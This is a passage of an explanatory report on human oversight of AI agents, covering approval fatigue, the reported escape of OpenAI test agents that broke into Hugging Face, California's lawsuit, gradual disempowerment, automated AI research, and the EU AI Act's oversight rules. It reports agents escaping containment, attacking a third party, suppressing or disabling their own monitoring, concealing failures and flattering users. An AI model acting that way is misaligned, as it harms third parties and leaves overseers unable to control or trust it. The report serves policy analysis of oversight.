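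This would give her more control than 2,000 quick glances, provided that the software recognises the irreversible actions. The classification is uncertain, because Anthropic's model often had no information about what happened after an action. A command to delete a file, for example, looks the same whether or not there is a backup, but without one the deletion can be disastrous. Approving plans is another good use of her time. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people read them, and the online shop's manager could have caught her agent's mistake by reading its plan.

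Agents can also reduce the supervisor's workload by asking questions when they are unsure. Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. But this doesn't catch mistakes the agent is confident about, such as picking the wrong date.

### How agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, because of the way companies now build agents, supervising them makes people worse at supervising.

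The argument starts with a conflict for the user, who wants the agent to finish her work but must also slow it down to check it. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose some of the skill and knowledge they need to spot mistakes, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

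Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that Bainbridge's industrial plants did not have. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. Suppose users approve a flawed plan 95 per cent of the time when the agent gives a short, confident summary, but 80 per cent of the time when it gives a longer one that lists the doubtful points. Training that rewards approval would favour the confident summary. The next version of the agent would then be harder to check, its tired users would approve even more of its plans, and their approvals would again count as success.

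Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. They cite research in which agents concealed their failures, and other work in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that flattered them. The short-term part of their argument has stronger support. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study fits it well, although 50 harmless requests also give people some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

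One proposal is for developers to build in "strategic friction." Before an important step, the software might have the user write down her own view, ask her what evidence would change her mind, or require her to verify the action explicitly. Developers should also reduce the number of decisions she has to make by fixing in advance what the agent may do alone, grouping related changes for a single review, and leaving simple checks to software.

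Organisations that deploy agents should give overseers breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They should drop productivity targets that punish careful review, and should not ask people to approve work they benefit from. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers find them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results to rate staff.

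Friction takes time, however. A person who spent one minute writing down her view of each of 2,000 daily requests would need more than 33 hours a day, so organisations have to cut the number of decisions before adding this step. The heart-sound trial also gives some reason to doubt that judging first helps. Planted errors are more promising, because an organisation can use them to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. Anthropic's test with the dangerous command worked in much the same way.

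Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine judge a result, whereas people using an agent have to authorise an action in the middle of a running plan. They accept that better explanations would help, but note that an exhausted person may not read them. They also doubt that better-behaved agents will soon make oversight unnecessary, because those agents are trained partly on tired people's approvals.

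Anthropic's classifier weakens the case for having software check only what needs no judgement, because it caught most of the commands that people missed, including some that take judgement to recognise. It may therefore make sense to spend less effort on helping people approve commands and more on having them test the classifier. A person who tests it each month with 100 dangerous commands and some harmless ones would learn more about the system's safety than someone who approves 2,000 requests a day.

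### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment that should have isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They accessed five customer datasets. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* has three authors, two of whom work at Hugging Face.

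Nobody could have approved each action. If each agent made 200 requests and each request took 30 seconds to review, 700 agents would need about 146 full-time reviewers. OpenAI relied on limits set in advance, which failed, and its monitoring did not stop the agents in time. A person who knew what was happening could have stepped in during the two and a half days, so speed was not the only problem. Like Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Hugging Face and its customers had not agreed to take part in a company's test.

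On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. A public interest law nonprofit had already sued over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

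In his complaint, Bonta rejects the idea that nobody is responsible because the agents acted independently. He calls talk of "rogue" AI science fiction and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). This is the usual reply to Matthias's responsibility gap. OpenAI may not have been able to predict which company its agents would attack, but it could have foreseen that they might get out and attack somebody.

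The strength of that argument depends partly on what OpenAI knew before July. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If many of these incidents came before the break-in, OpenAI had ample warning, but the count is weaker evidence if most came later or were trivial.

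OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The objection about being singled out may be fair, but it doesn't help OpenAI on foreseeability, because a danger that every lab knows about is easier to foresee.

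The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An automated check that replaces human approval is useful only if the agent cannot switch it off.

California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from its investigation. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on earlier research that divides accountability into three phases, in which someone gives an account of what they did, others question it, and the questioners reach a judgement. An agent's log can help with the account, but a court cannot fine the agent. If the company holding the logs does not share them, the process stalls before anyone can ask the right questions. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

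California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and it wants any profits OpenAI made from them. It also seeks penalties of US$2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total US$400,000, which would matter far less to a company of OpenAI's size than the orders would. The court could count violations differently.

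### Which cases the law already covers

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers and followed its advice, which was wrong. The airline refused to honour that advice. The tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$812.

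The same reasoning should apply to many AI agents. If the online shop's agent promises a customer a refund that the manager never intended, the shop has made a false statement to its own customer, and it makes little difference that software wrote it. Medsker and Virmani point out that Moffatt's case was unusually easy because he had suffered one clear loss with one cause and could take his claim to an accessible tribunal.

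In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the agents, ran them and built the environment that failed to contain them, so nobody has to divide the blame among several companies. It is less clear which laws apply. Criminal laws against hacking usually require a person to have broken in knowingly, and it appears that no person at OpenAI intended this attack. Like Sparrow's commander, the company may have been reckless without committing the offence that a human attacker would have. California's civil claims largely avoid this problem because they concern OpenAI's own business practices. Other states are taking a similar approach. In August, a coalition asserted that the company may have broken existing consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

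The problem of many hands makes liability harder to prove when several companies supply parts of an agent and the victim has no contract with any of them. Suppose an accounting firm uses a start-up's agent, which runs on a large lab's model. While tidying a folder that the firm shares with a client's supplier, the agent permanently deletes the supplier's invoices. The firm gave the agent access to the whole folder, the start-up did not require confirmation before deletions, and the lab's model misinterpreted the task. To prove negligence, the supplier must show that at least one of the three companies was careless and that this caused the loss, but those companies hold all the records.

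The supplier might try product liability instead, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. But a court normally wants to know what the defect was, and according to National Law Review, often nobody knows precisely why a generative AI system made a particular choice. It is also disputed whether software counts as a product. According to an overview from George Mason University, a chatbot company has argued that product liability does not apply to a service or to intangible content. That defence seems weaker for an agent that deletes files than for a chatbot, since the harm comes from what the agent does and not from ideas it expresses.

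American courts have not settled these questions. The law firm McGuireWoods (December 2025) described claims against OpenAI over its chatbot, including failure to warn users, as untested theories. Florida has since sued the company under strict product liability, according to National Law Review, but that case also concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability that would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove what caused their loss.

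Courts could reach a workable answer on the supplier's liability without new legal theories by looking at who controlled each safeguard. The accounting firm could have limited the agent to one folder, and the start-up could have made deletions reversible for 30 days. Either precaution would have been cheap and would have worked whatever the model did, so a court could find its omission careless without an explanation of the model's choice. The hard cases are those in which every company took sensible precautions and agents from several of them still combined to cause a loss that none had reason to expect. Negligence law would probably leave that loss with the victim, unless legislators made the companies that profit from agents pay for it through insurance or a common fund.

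## Gradual disempowerment: losing control of whole fields

People can lose influence if the institutions around them stop needing them. An insurance fund could compensate a company whose invoices an AI agent deleted, but this loss of influence may involve no damage that a fund or court would recognise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose influence in this way through ordinary improvements in AI, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

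### The argument in six steps

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work, taxes, soldiers and attention.
3. AI can increasingly replace these contributions, and competition rewards the companies and governments that replace them.
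4. The less a system depends on people, the weaker both kinds of influence become. If a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may also pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
6. People could therefore lose influence over all of them permanently. In the worst case, they could no longer secure food and shelter.

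The argument rests mostly on the claim that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so most companies have to pay people and sell to them. Governments need educated workers to tax, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. Governments also need soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideologies have been limited too, because a belief that ruins its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it. AI systems could remove that limit by producing and spreading ideas themselves.

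People can lose control of an industry without anyone deciding to exclude them. Suppose three haulage companies compete for contracts, and one lets software choose its suppliers and routes without human approval. Its costs fall by 10 per cent, the other two lose customers, and within a few years all three work the same way. No director wanted to reduce human influence over the economy, and customers got lower prices. If a law required human approval at all three companies, none would lose customers to the others for keeping people involved, but a foreign competitor could still undercut them. Companies also gain a competitive advantage from automation only where it works.

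Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, but lose their say over the direction of the economy and the state. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable. Relative disempowerment requires fewer assumptions and is easier to overlook, because growth and incomes could look healthy throughout.

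### From tax revenue to political influence

Suppose a government collects €300 billion a year from taxes on workers' wages and spending, and €100 billion from taxes on company profits. AI then takes over much of the country's work. Taxes on workers now bring in only €100 billion, but the government taxes the growing profits of AI companies and collects €400 billion from business. Its total revenue has risen to €500 billion, but the share that comes from workers has fallen from 75 to 20 per cent.

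A general strike now threatens a fifth of the budget, down from three-quarters. Spending on schools brings in less tax from better-paid graduates than it used to, so the finance ministry sees less reason for it. A few companies provide most of the revenue, and ministers take notice when a company talks about moving its data centres abroad. The companies ask for lower taxes on AI and fewer rules that require human staff. If they get both, replacing the remaining workers becomes cheaper and the workers' share of revenue falls further. The companies can also spend some of their gains on advertising and lobbying to persuade voters that this is good for them.

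The government could prevent poverty by paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Households that live on these payments rely on a government that no longer depends on them.

Raising taxes on wages would not restore the old balance. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of national income:

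maximum labour tax revenue = L / (1 + εL)

L is labour's share of national income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1 and labour receives 60 per cent of national income, the most the government can raise at any tax rate is 37.5 per cent of national income. If labour's share falls to 20 per cent, the maximum is about 17 per cent.

Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are small units of text that providers usually use to measure and bill usage. A 10 per cent tax on €1 of use would raise 10 cents for the country where the customer is, rather than the one that hosts the model. The tax would replace some of the lost revenue but would not give workers back the power to withhold revenue. Because it would apply only to final consumers, the government would still have a financial interest in people having money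 to spend.

Every link in this chain depends on a choice that somebody could make differently. Ministers could refuse the companies' requests, and voters could remove ministers who agree to them. The chain would make those choices harder, but people might still make them.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that a government becomes less responsive to its people when it needs them less. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

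The Gulf monarchies fit the idea of relative disempowerment quite well. Many of their citizens receive generous public benefits but have little power over their rulers. Foreigners, who cannot vote, do much of the work and make up nearly 90% of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. A workforce without political rights is probably the closest existing parallel to AI labour.

It is less clear that oil caused these arrangements. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil in 1938. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive oil money if they are strong before it arrives. But Norway still taxes wages heavily and needs its workers, so its example doesn't show what happens when a democracy can do without them.

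The comparison understates the danger in one respect. An oil state still needs people to staff its police, army and ministries, and those people can refuse orders or change sides. A government that also automated these jobs would not need people's cooperation, which every dictator so far has needed.

In another respect, the comparison with oil is too favourable to governments, because oil lies under a country's own territory, while the profits from AI may go to companies based elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies already move digital assets to low-tax countries, and that a few rich countries hold most of the advanced chips and leading models. A country that imports its AI could therefore lose the taxes its workers pay without gaining anything like oil revenue to replace them. Its government would still need its citizens, but would have less money to serve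 them.

### Good decisions that citizens cannot follow

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that outcomes will get worse, but John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) had earlier described a loss that can occur even when outcomes improve. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part, rather than for a seizure of power by machines.

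He argues that a legitimate public decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy, which he defines as the property that gives a procedure rightful authority to coerce people. It also weakens political consent, because citizens can hardly agree through their representatives to a procedure that neither they nor their representatives can understand.

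Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses to illustrate the problem. Software assigns each arriving item to any shelf with space, so a novel may sit beside a frying pan. This saves space and time, but workers can no longer find anything unless the software plots a route for them. They know what the system is for but cannot follow how it works. This matters little in a warehouse. Danaher fears that governments could adopt such systems one at a time, each for good reasons, until nobody can follow how the state reaches its decisions.

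If a tax office uses software to choose whom to audit, Danaher argues, citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors the software uses, although they need not understand every detail. Telling them that it finds likely tax evaders isn't enough. He says this scrutiny is difficult because companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each new algorithm interacts with many older ones.

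Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle these systems. The audit software may recover money for hospitals and treat minorities more fairly than a prejudiced inspector would. He holds that legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, so a government has to weigh one against the other. He is pessimistic about finding an arrangement that fully preserves both.

Requiring people to understand the procedure may be too strict. Few voters can follow how a central bank sets interest rates, but many accept its authority because experts outside the bank can criticise its reasoning and parliament can change its mandate. A similar standard for algorithms would require that independent experts can examine a system and elected representatives can change it. Australia's aged care tool failed even this easier standard when it took effect, because outsiders could not see the whole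 formula.

### Objections and replies

Voters and owners keep their formal powers no matter how much work AI does. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter pays income tax. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments court them because they turn out to vote. Shareholders can replace a board that lets software run the company badly. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, which suggests that institutions can still correct themselves.

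The usual reply is that people can keep formal power after losing real influence. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which people still vote and representatives still approve budgets, but they only ratify what AI systems recommend. In the paper's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These numbers are weak evidence because the model assumes the feedback loops it is meant to demonstrate. Australia's aged care delegates, who decide in name only, are a better example.

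On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost their position to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the old sources of wealth is not enough to keep power, though the aristocrats lost theirs to other people rather than to machines. Most people also own too little for shareholders' power to protect them. The pensioners' influence is harder to explain away. They live in states that still need workers and soldiers, many of whom have parents drawing a pension, but the pensioners' influence is still good evidence that votes give people power on their own.

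AI that reliably does what its users want could also give people more power. An assistant could have told the Dutch parents which document was missing, drafted their objections and compared their cases with thousands of others. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests in negotiations and politics.

But they reply that AIs can each obey their users and still together produce a result nobody wants. For example, every company's AI might correctly advise it to replace its staff, but if all the companies do so, they lose the customers who lived on those wages. People with more money could also buy better AIs to act for them. How much AI strengthens ordinary people therefore depends on whether they can use it to secure laws and property while governments still need them. AI help with an appeal, for example, is always useful, but less so if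 nobody has to consider the appeal.

The argument's most serious weakness is that it predicts little that anyone can test soon. It sets no date, and a supporter could claim that rising prosperity hides relative disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that delegating decisions does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They argue that each step, from handing over authority to losing every realistic way of taking it back, needs its own evidence.

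Kulveit and colleagues partly meet this objection by proposing measures such as labour's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Researchers could use such figures to test parts of the argument, for example by comparing countries where labour's share of income fell at different speeds and checking whether governments became less responsive to what most voters wanted. If they did not, the claim that influence depends on economic contribution would look much weaker. No study can establish in advance that a loss is permanent, so that part of the argument will remain a matter of judgement.

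### How much of AI research people still steer

AI research is one of the few fields with figures on how much people still contribute. It also matters more than most fields, because faster AI research would lead AI to replace people in other fields sooner.

Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites Google DeepMind statistics showing that AI was making 91.3 per cent of the laboratory's code changes by September 2026. But only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge a change into the shared code counted as fully autonomous, meaning that a person had given instructions fewer than three times. In the other 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote central parts. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) adds that Google reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress.

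AI had taken over most of the coding, while people still steered most of the work. AI's share of coding can grow quickly. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the share across Google rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and then to 75 per cent, with human developers reviewing the results. There is no comparable series for how much people steer the work, so the 88.1 per cent could be stable or falling fast.

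The number of instructions is also a crude measure of control. A programmer who chooses the right experiment in a single sentence steers the work far more than one who types "continue" five times. Counting code changes also misses much of research, including the decision about what to study. In *When AI Builds AI*, the January 2026 report of an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues concluded that the existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that it relied on what companies chose to disclose.

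Google DeepMind's statements differ in emphasis. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists two warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, and it puts the chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31 per cent. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. Both can be true if AI speeds up work that people still direct. An executive promoting new models also has a reason to choose the more impressive description.

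Huxiu cites Amdahl's law as reassurance. This rule from computing says that the steps nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole. But the law also implies that the pressure to remove people grows as AI speeds up the other steps. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, including 20 that people spend steering it. Leaving them out would save 20 per cent of the time. If AI then does the other 80 hours of work in eight, the project takes 28 hours, and leaving people out would save 71 per cent. A laboratory that trusted its AI to choose the experiments could finish in eight hours while its rivals took 28. It would gain nothing if the AI chose badly, but it would be much more tempted to try than before.

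### Proposals to slow automated AI development

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help relieve that pressure by supporting an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Clark, who works at Anthropic, wrote that the letter had about 1,337 signatories, including senior staff from all the major Western laboratories.

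Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in November for a law requiring laboratories to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposes outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. Huxiu reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested raising the permitted level of intelligence in stages. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* discusses a framework from Google DeepMind's founder that could include a coordinated slowdown among the leading laboratories if the risks became serious enough.

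These proposals count against the idea that people will not notice a loss of control until it is too late. They also support the claim that competition makes restraint difficult, since the signatories want governments to act rather than leaving each company to slow down alone. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because costly rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. But a compulsory wait would also delay the companies that asked for it, and whichever was ahead would lose the most.

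The employees' letter puts pressure on the companies partly because they still need the people who signed it. If AI took over most of those employees' work, a threat to resign would matter much less. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers in general to lose influence this way. If they are right, the staff have a strong reason to ask for limits now.

A waiting period would give outsiders time to test a model, but it would not ensure that people understand or direct the research that follows. A rule that applies only to models much stronger than their predecessors could also miss gradual change. If each new model were 10 per cent more capable than the last, on some agreed scale, none might trigger the waiting period, but the tenth would be about 2.6 times as capable as the original. Regulators could reduce this problem by comparing each model with the last one that outsiders had fully tested.

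## Rules and designs meant to keep humans in control

None of the recent proposals to slow AI development has become law, but the European Union has already passed a requirement for human oversight of individual AI systems. It is set out in Article 14 of the AI Act and covers every system that the Act classes as high-risk. The requirement does not apply yet, and critics argue that rules of this kind can protect the organisations that use the software more than the people it is used to judge.

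### What Article 14 requires

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. One covers sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The other covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

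- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend the system if it has reason to think using it is dangerous.

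These rules cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but they do less for self-control. An overseer can know about automation bias and still be affected by it, as the trained doctors in Pakistan were. Neither article limits how many cases one person may handle, so a caseworker could understand the software and have a working reject button but still have sixty files to review in a day.

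The Act also leaves out some harmful software, such as Robodebt's averaging, because it does not cover programs that only apply rules written entirely by people. It would probably cover the Dutch risk model, which derived its thresholds from data. The Act exempts military systems.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a wanted person's face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person, according to a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

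Suppose two people check each match, and each catches 80 per cent of the false ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If the second checker trusts the first, the pair will miss 20 per cent, no better than one person. Their mistakes can also overlap because both misread the same blurred image. If each person wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct matches, again independently, the pair will reject nearly 10 per cent, because one objection is enough to reject a match.

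*TechDispatch #2/2025*, a European Data Protection Supervisor report on how human oversight fails and how to improve it, discusses checks by two people. One person can review the other's decision, which leaves time for reflection, or both can judge at the same time without seeing each other's answers, so neither influences the other. The word "separately" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act suggests that the two people should at least form their own views.

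EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are the settings where a false match is most likely to lead to arrest or refusal of entry.

### When the duty applies

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because the technical standards and several national authorities were not ready.

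| Type of system | Date from which Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems already on the market or in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in their design |

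The last row creates a large gap. If a company first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not change the design significantly. A bank could therefore still be using it in 2035 without any duty under Article 14. Credit models need regular updates, which may close the gap, but a provider would have a reason to keep those updates small.

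The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees working with AI understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter rule requiring competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

Regulators will also have to work out how to recognise compliance. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is much harder to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer recognises automation bias. Without these definitions, a provider could satisfy an inspector with a manual and a training certificate.

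### Green's criticism

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government software in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others emphasize officials' discretion or require their involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that nearly all these policies assume, without testing, that people can oversee the software effectively, and that the evidence suggests they cannot.

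The more original part of the criticism is that promising human review can get faulty software approved and help its vendor and buyer deflect blame. Suppose a city wants to buy software that predicts which children are at risk of neglect, and critics object that it is often wrong. The city responds by promising that a social worker will review every score, and the council approves software it might otherwise have rejected. If the social worker cannot tell which scores are wrong, the errors remain. When a family suffers, the vendor can say that its product only gave advice, and the city can say that a professional made the decision.

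The evidence for the first claim is good, but it better supports saying that people "often cannot" do what these policies ask than that they "cannot". In experiments, some reviewers made a machine's results worse, but cardiologists caught most of a language model's fabrications.

It is harder to show that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the rule. England's school grading in 2020 is a suggestive case. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, which made the process look more careful than it was. The EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

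*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government.

### Justify the system and test the oversight

Green proposes shifting the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and give evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

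A housing agency could test its planned oversight on 2,000 old claims for which investigators have established the right answer. Suppose the software gets 100 of them wrong. Caseworkers then review all the claims on the usual screen, at the usual sixty files a day. If they add more errors than they correct, the plan has failed, and the agency can change the screen, send staff fewer cases or abandon the software. If caseworkers caught 40 per cent of the software's 100 errors, that rate would be uncertain by about ten points either way, but measuring it is still far better than assuming that review works.

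A similar test could have shown Robodebt's errors before the scheme began. Compliance officers had thousands of old files with fortnightly payroll records obtained from employers. The department could have taken 1,000 of these files, spread each person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the resulting debts with those based on the payroll records.

People may concentrate harder during a test than in their third year on the job, so the agency has to keep testing. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. This measures screeners' attention and gives them practice at finding something that rarely appears. A benefits agency could insert invented claims with known errors, provided no real claimant waited longer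 as a result.

Democratic approval is the weaker half of the proposal. The Dutch parliament passed the childcare benefit law without a hardship clause and supported a tough policy on fraud. The public might well have approved the risk model in a vote, since it did not select most voters. Requiring approval would still have forced the tax authority to disclose that the model existed and used nationality, so lawyers and journalists could have challenged it years earlier.

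### The case for reviewing each decision

The strongest reason to keep individual review is that software has to generalise. The computer scientist Reuben Binns has argued that individual justice means judging each case on its own merits, which an algorithm cannot do because it treats people alike when their data are alike. Two tenants may have missed the same number of rent payments, one because he gambled and the other because she was in a coma. Software with no field for comas will treat them identically, however accurate it is on average. A test on 2,000 old claims will not reveal the problem unless one of them involves a similar emergency.

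Reviewers can also catch faults that nobody anticipated. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of possible child neglect, and staff decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Green accepts that these workers overrode many errors. The staff could look up a family's records themselves, which helps to explain why they did better than doctors who had only the same heart sound as the machine.

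There is also a political argument for letting officials make exceptions. An institution can approve a harsh rule, test it and apply it accurately to thousands of people, but an official with that power can at least spare the family whose case she is handling. The Dutch mother who underpaid by €200 needed such an official more than a better-tested risk model.

None of this refutes Green, who accepts human review where it works but objects to assuming that it does. The two positions can be combined by keeping individual review wherever the reviewer has information or discretion that the software lacks, and requiring the agency to prove that reviewers use it well. Where no one can oversee the software effectively, the law can stop requiring them to, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does for people in self-driving cars.

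### Auditing what reviewers do

Many organisations count how often staff override a system, but the number is hard to interpret by itself. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says this raises doubts about how independent their judgement was. The high rate could also mean that the system was usually right.

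An auditor can settle the question with two samples. Suppose staff review 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and override 500. Experts re-examine some of the overrides and find 75 per cent of them right. They also re-examine some of the decisions that staff accepted and find 4 per cent of those wrong. For all 10,000 decisions, that implies:

- 375 errors corrected and 125 errors introduced
- 380 errors missed among the 9,500 accepted decisions
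- 755 errors by the software alone, and 505 after review.

Staff review reduced the error rate from 7.6 to 5.1 per cent, although staff missed half of the software's mistakes. An audit of only the cases where staff overrode the software would have found none of these missed mistakes. Finding them requires experts who can establish the right answer, which is expensive. For a judgement such as the risk of future violence, the right answer may never be clear.

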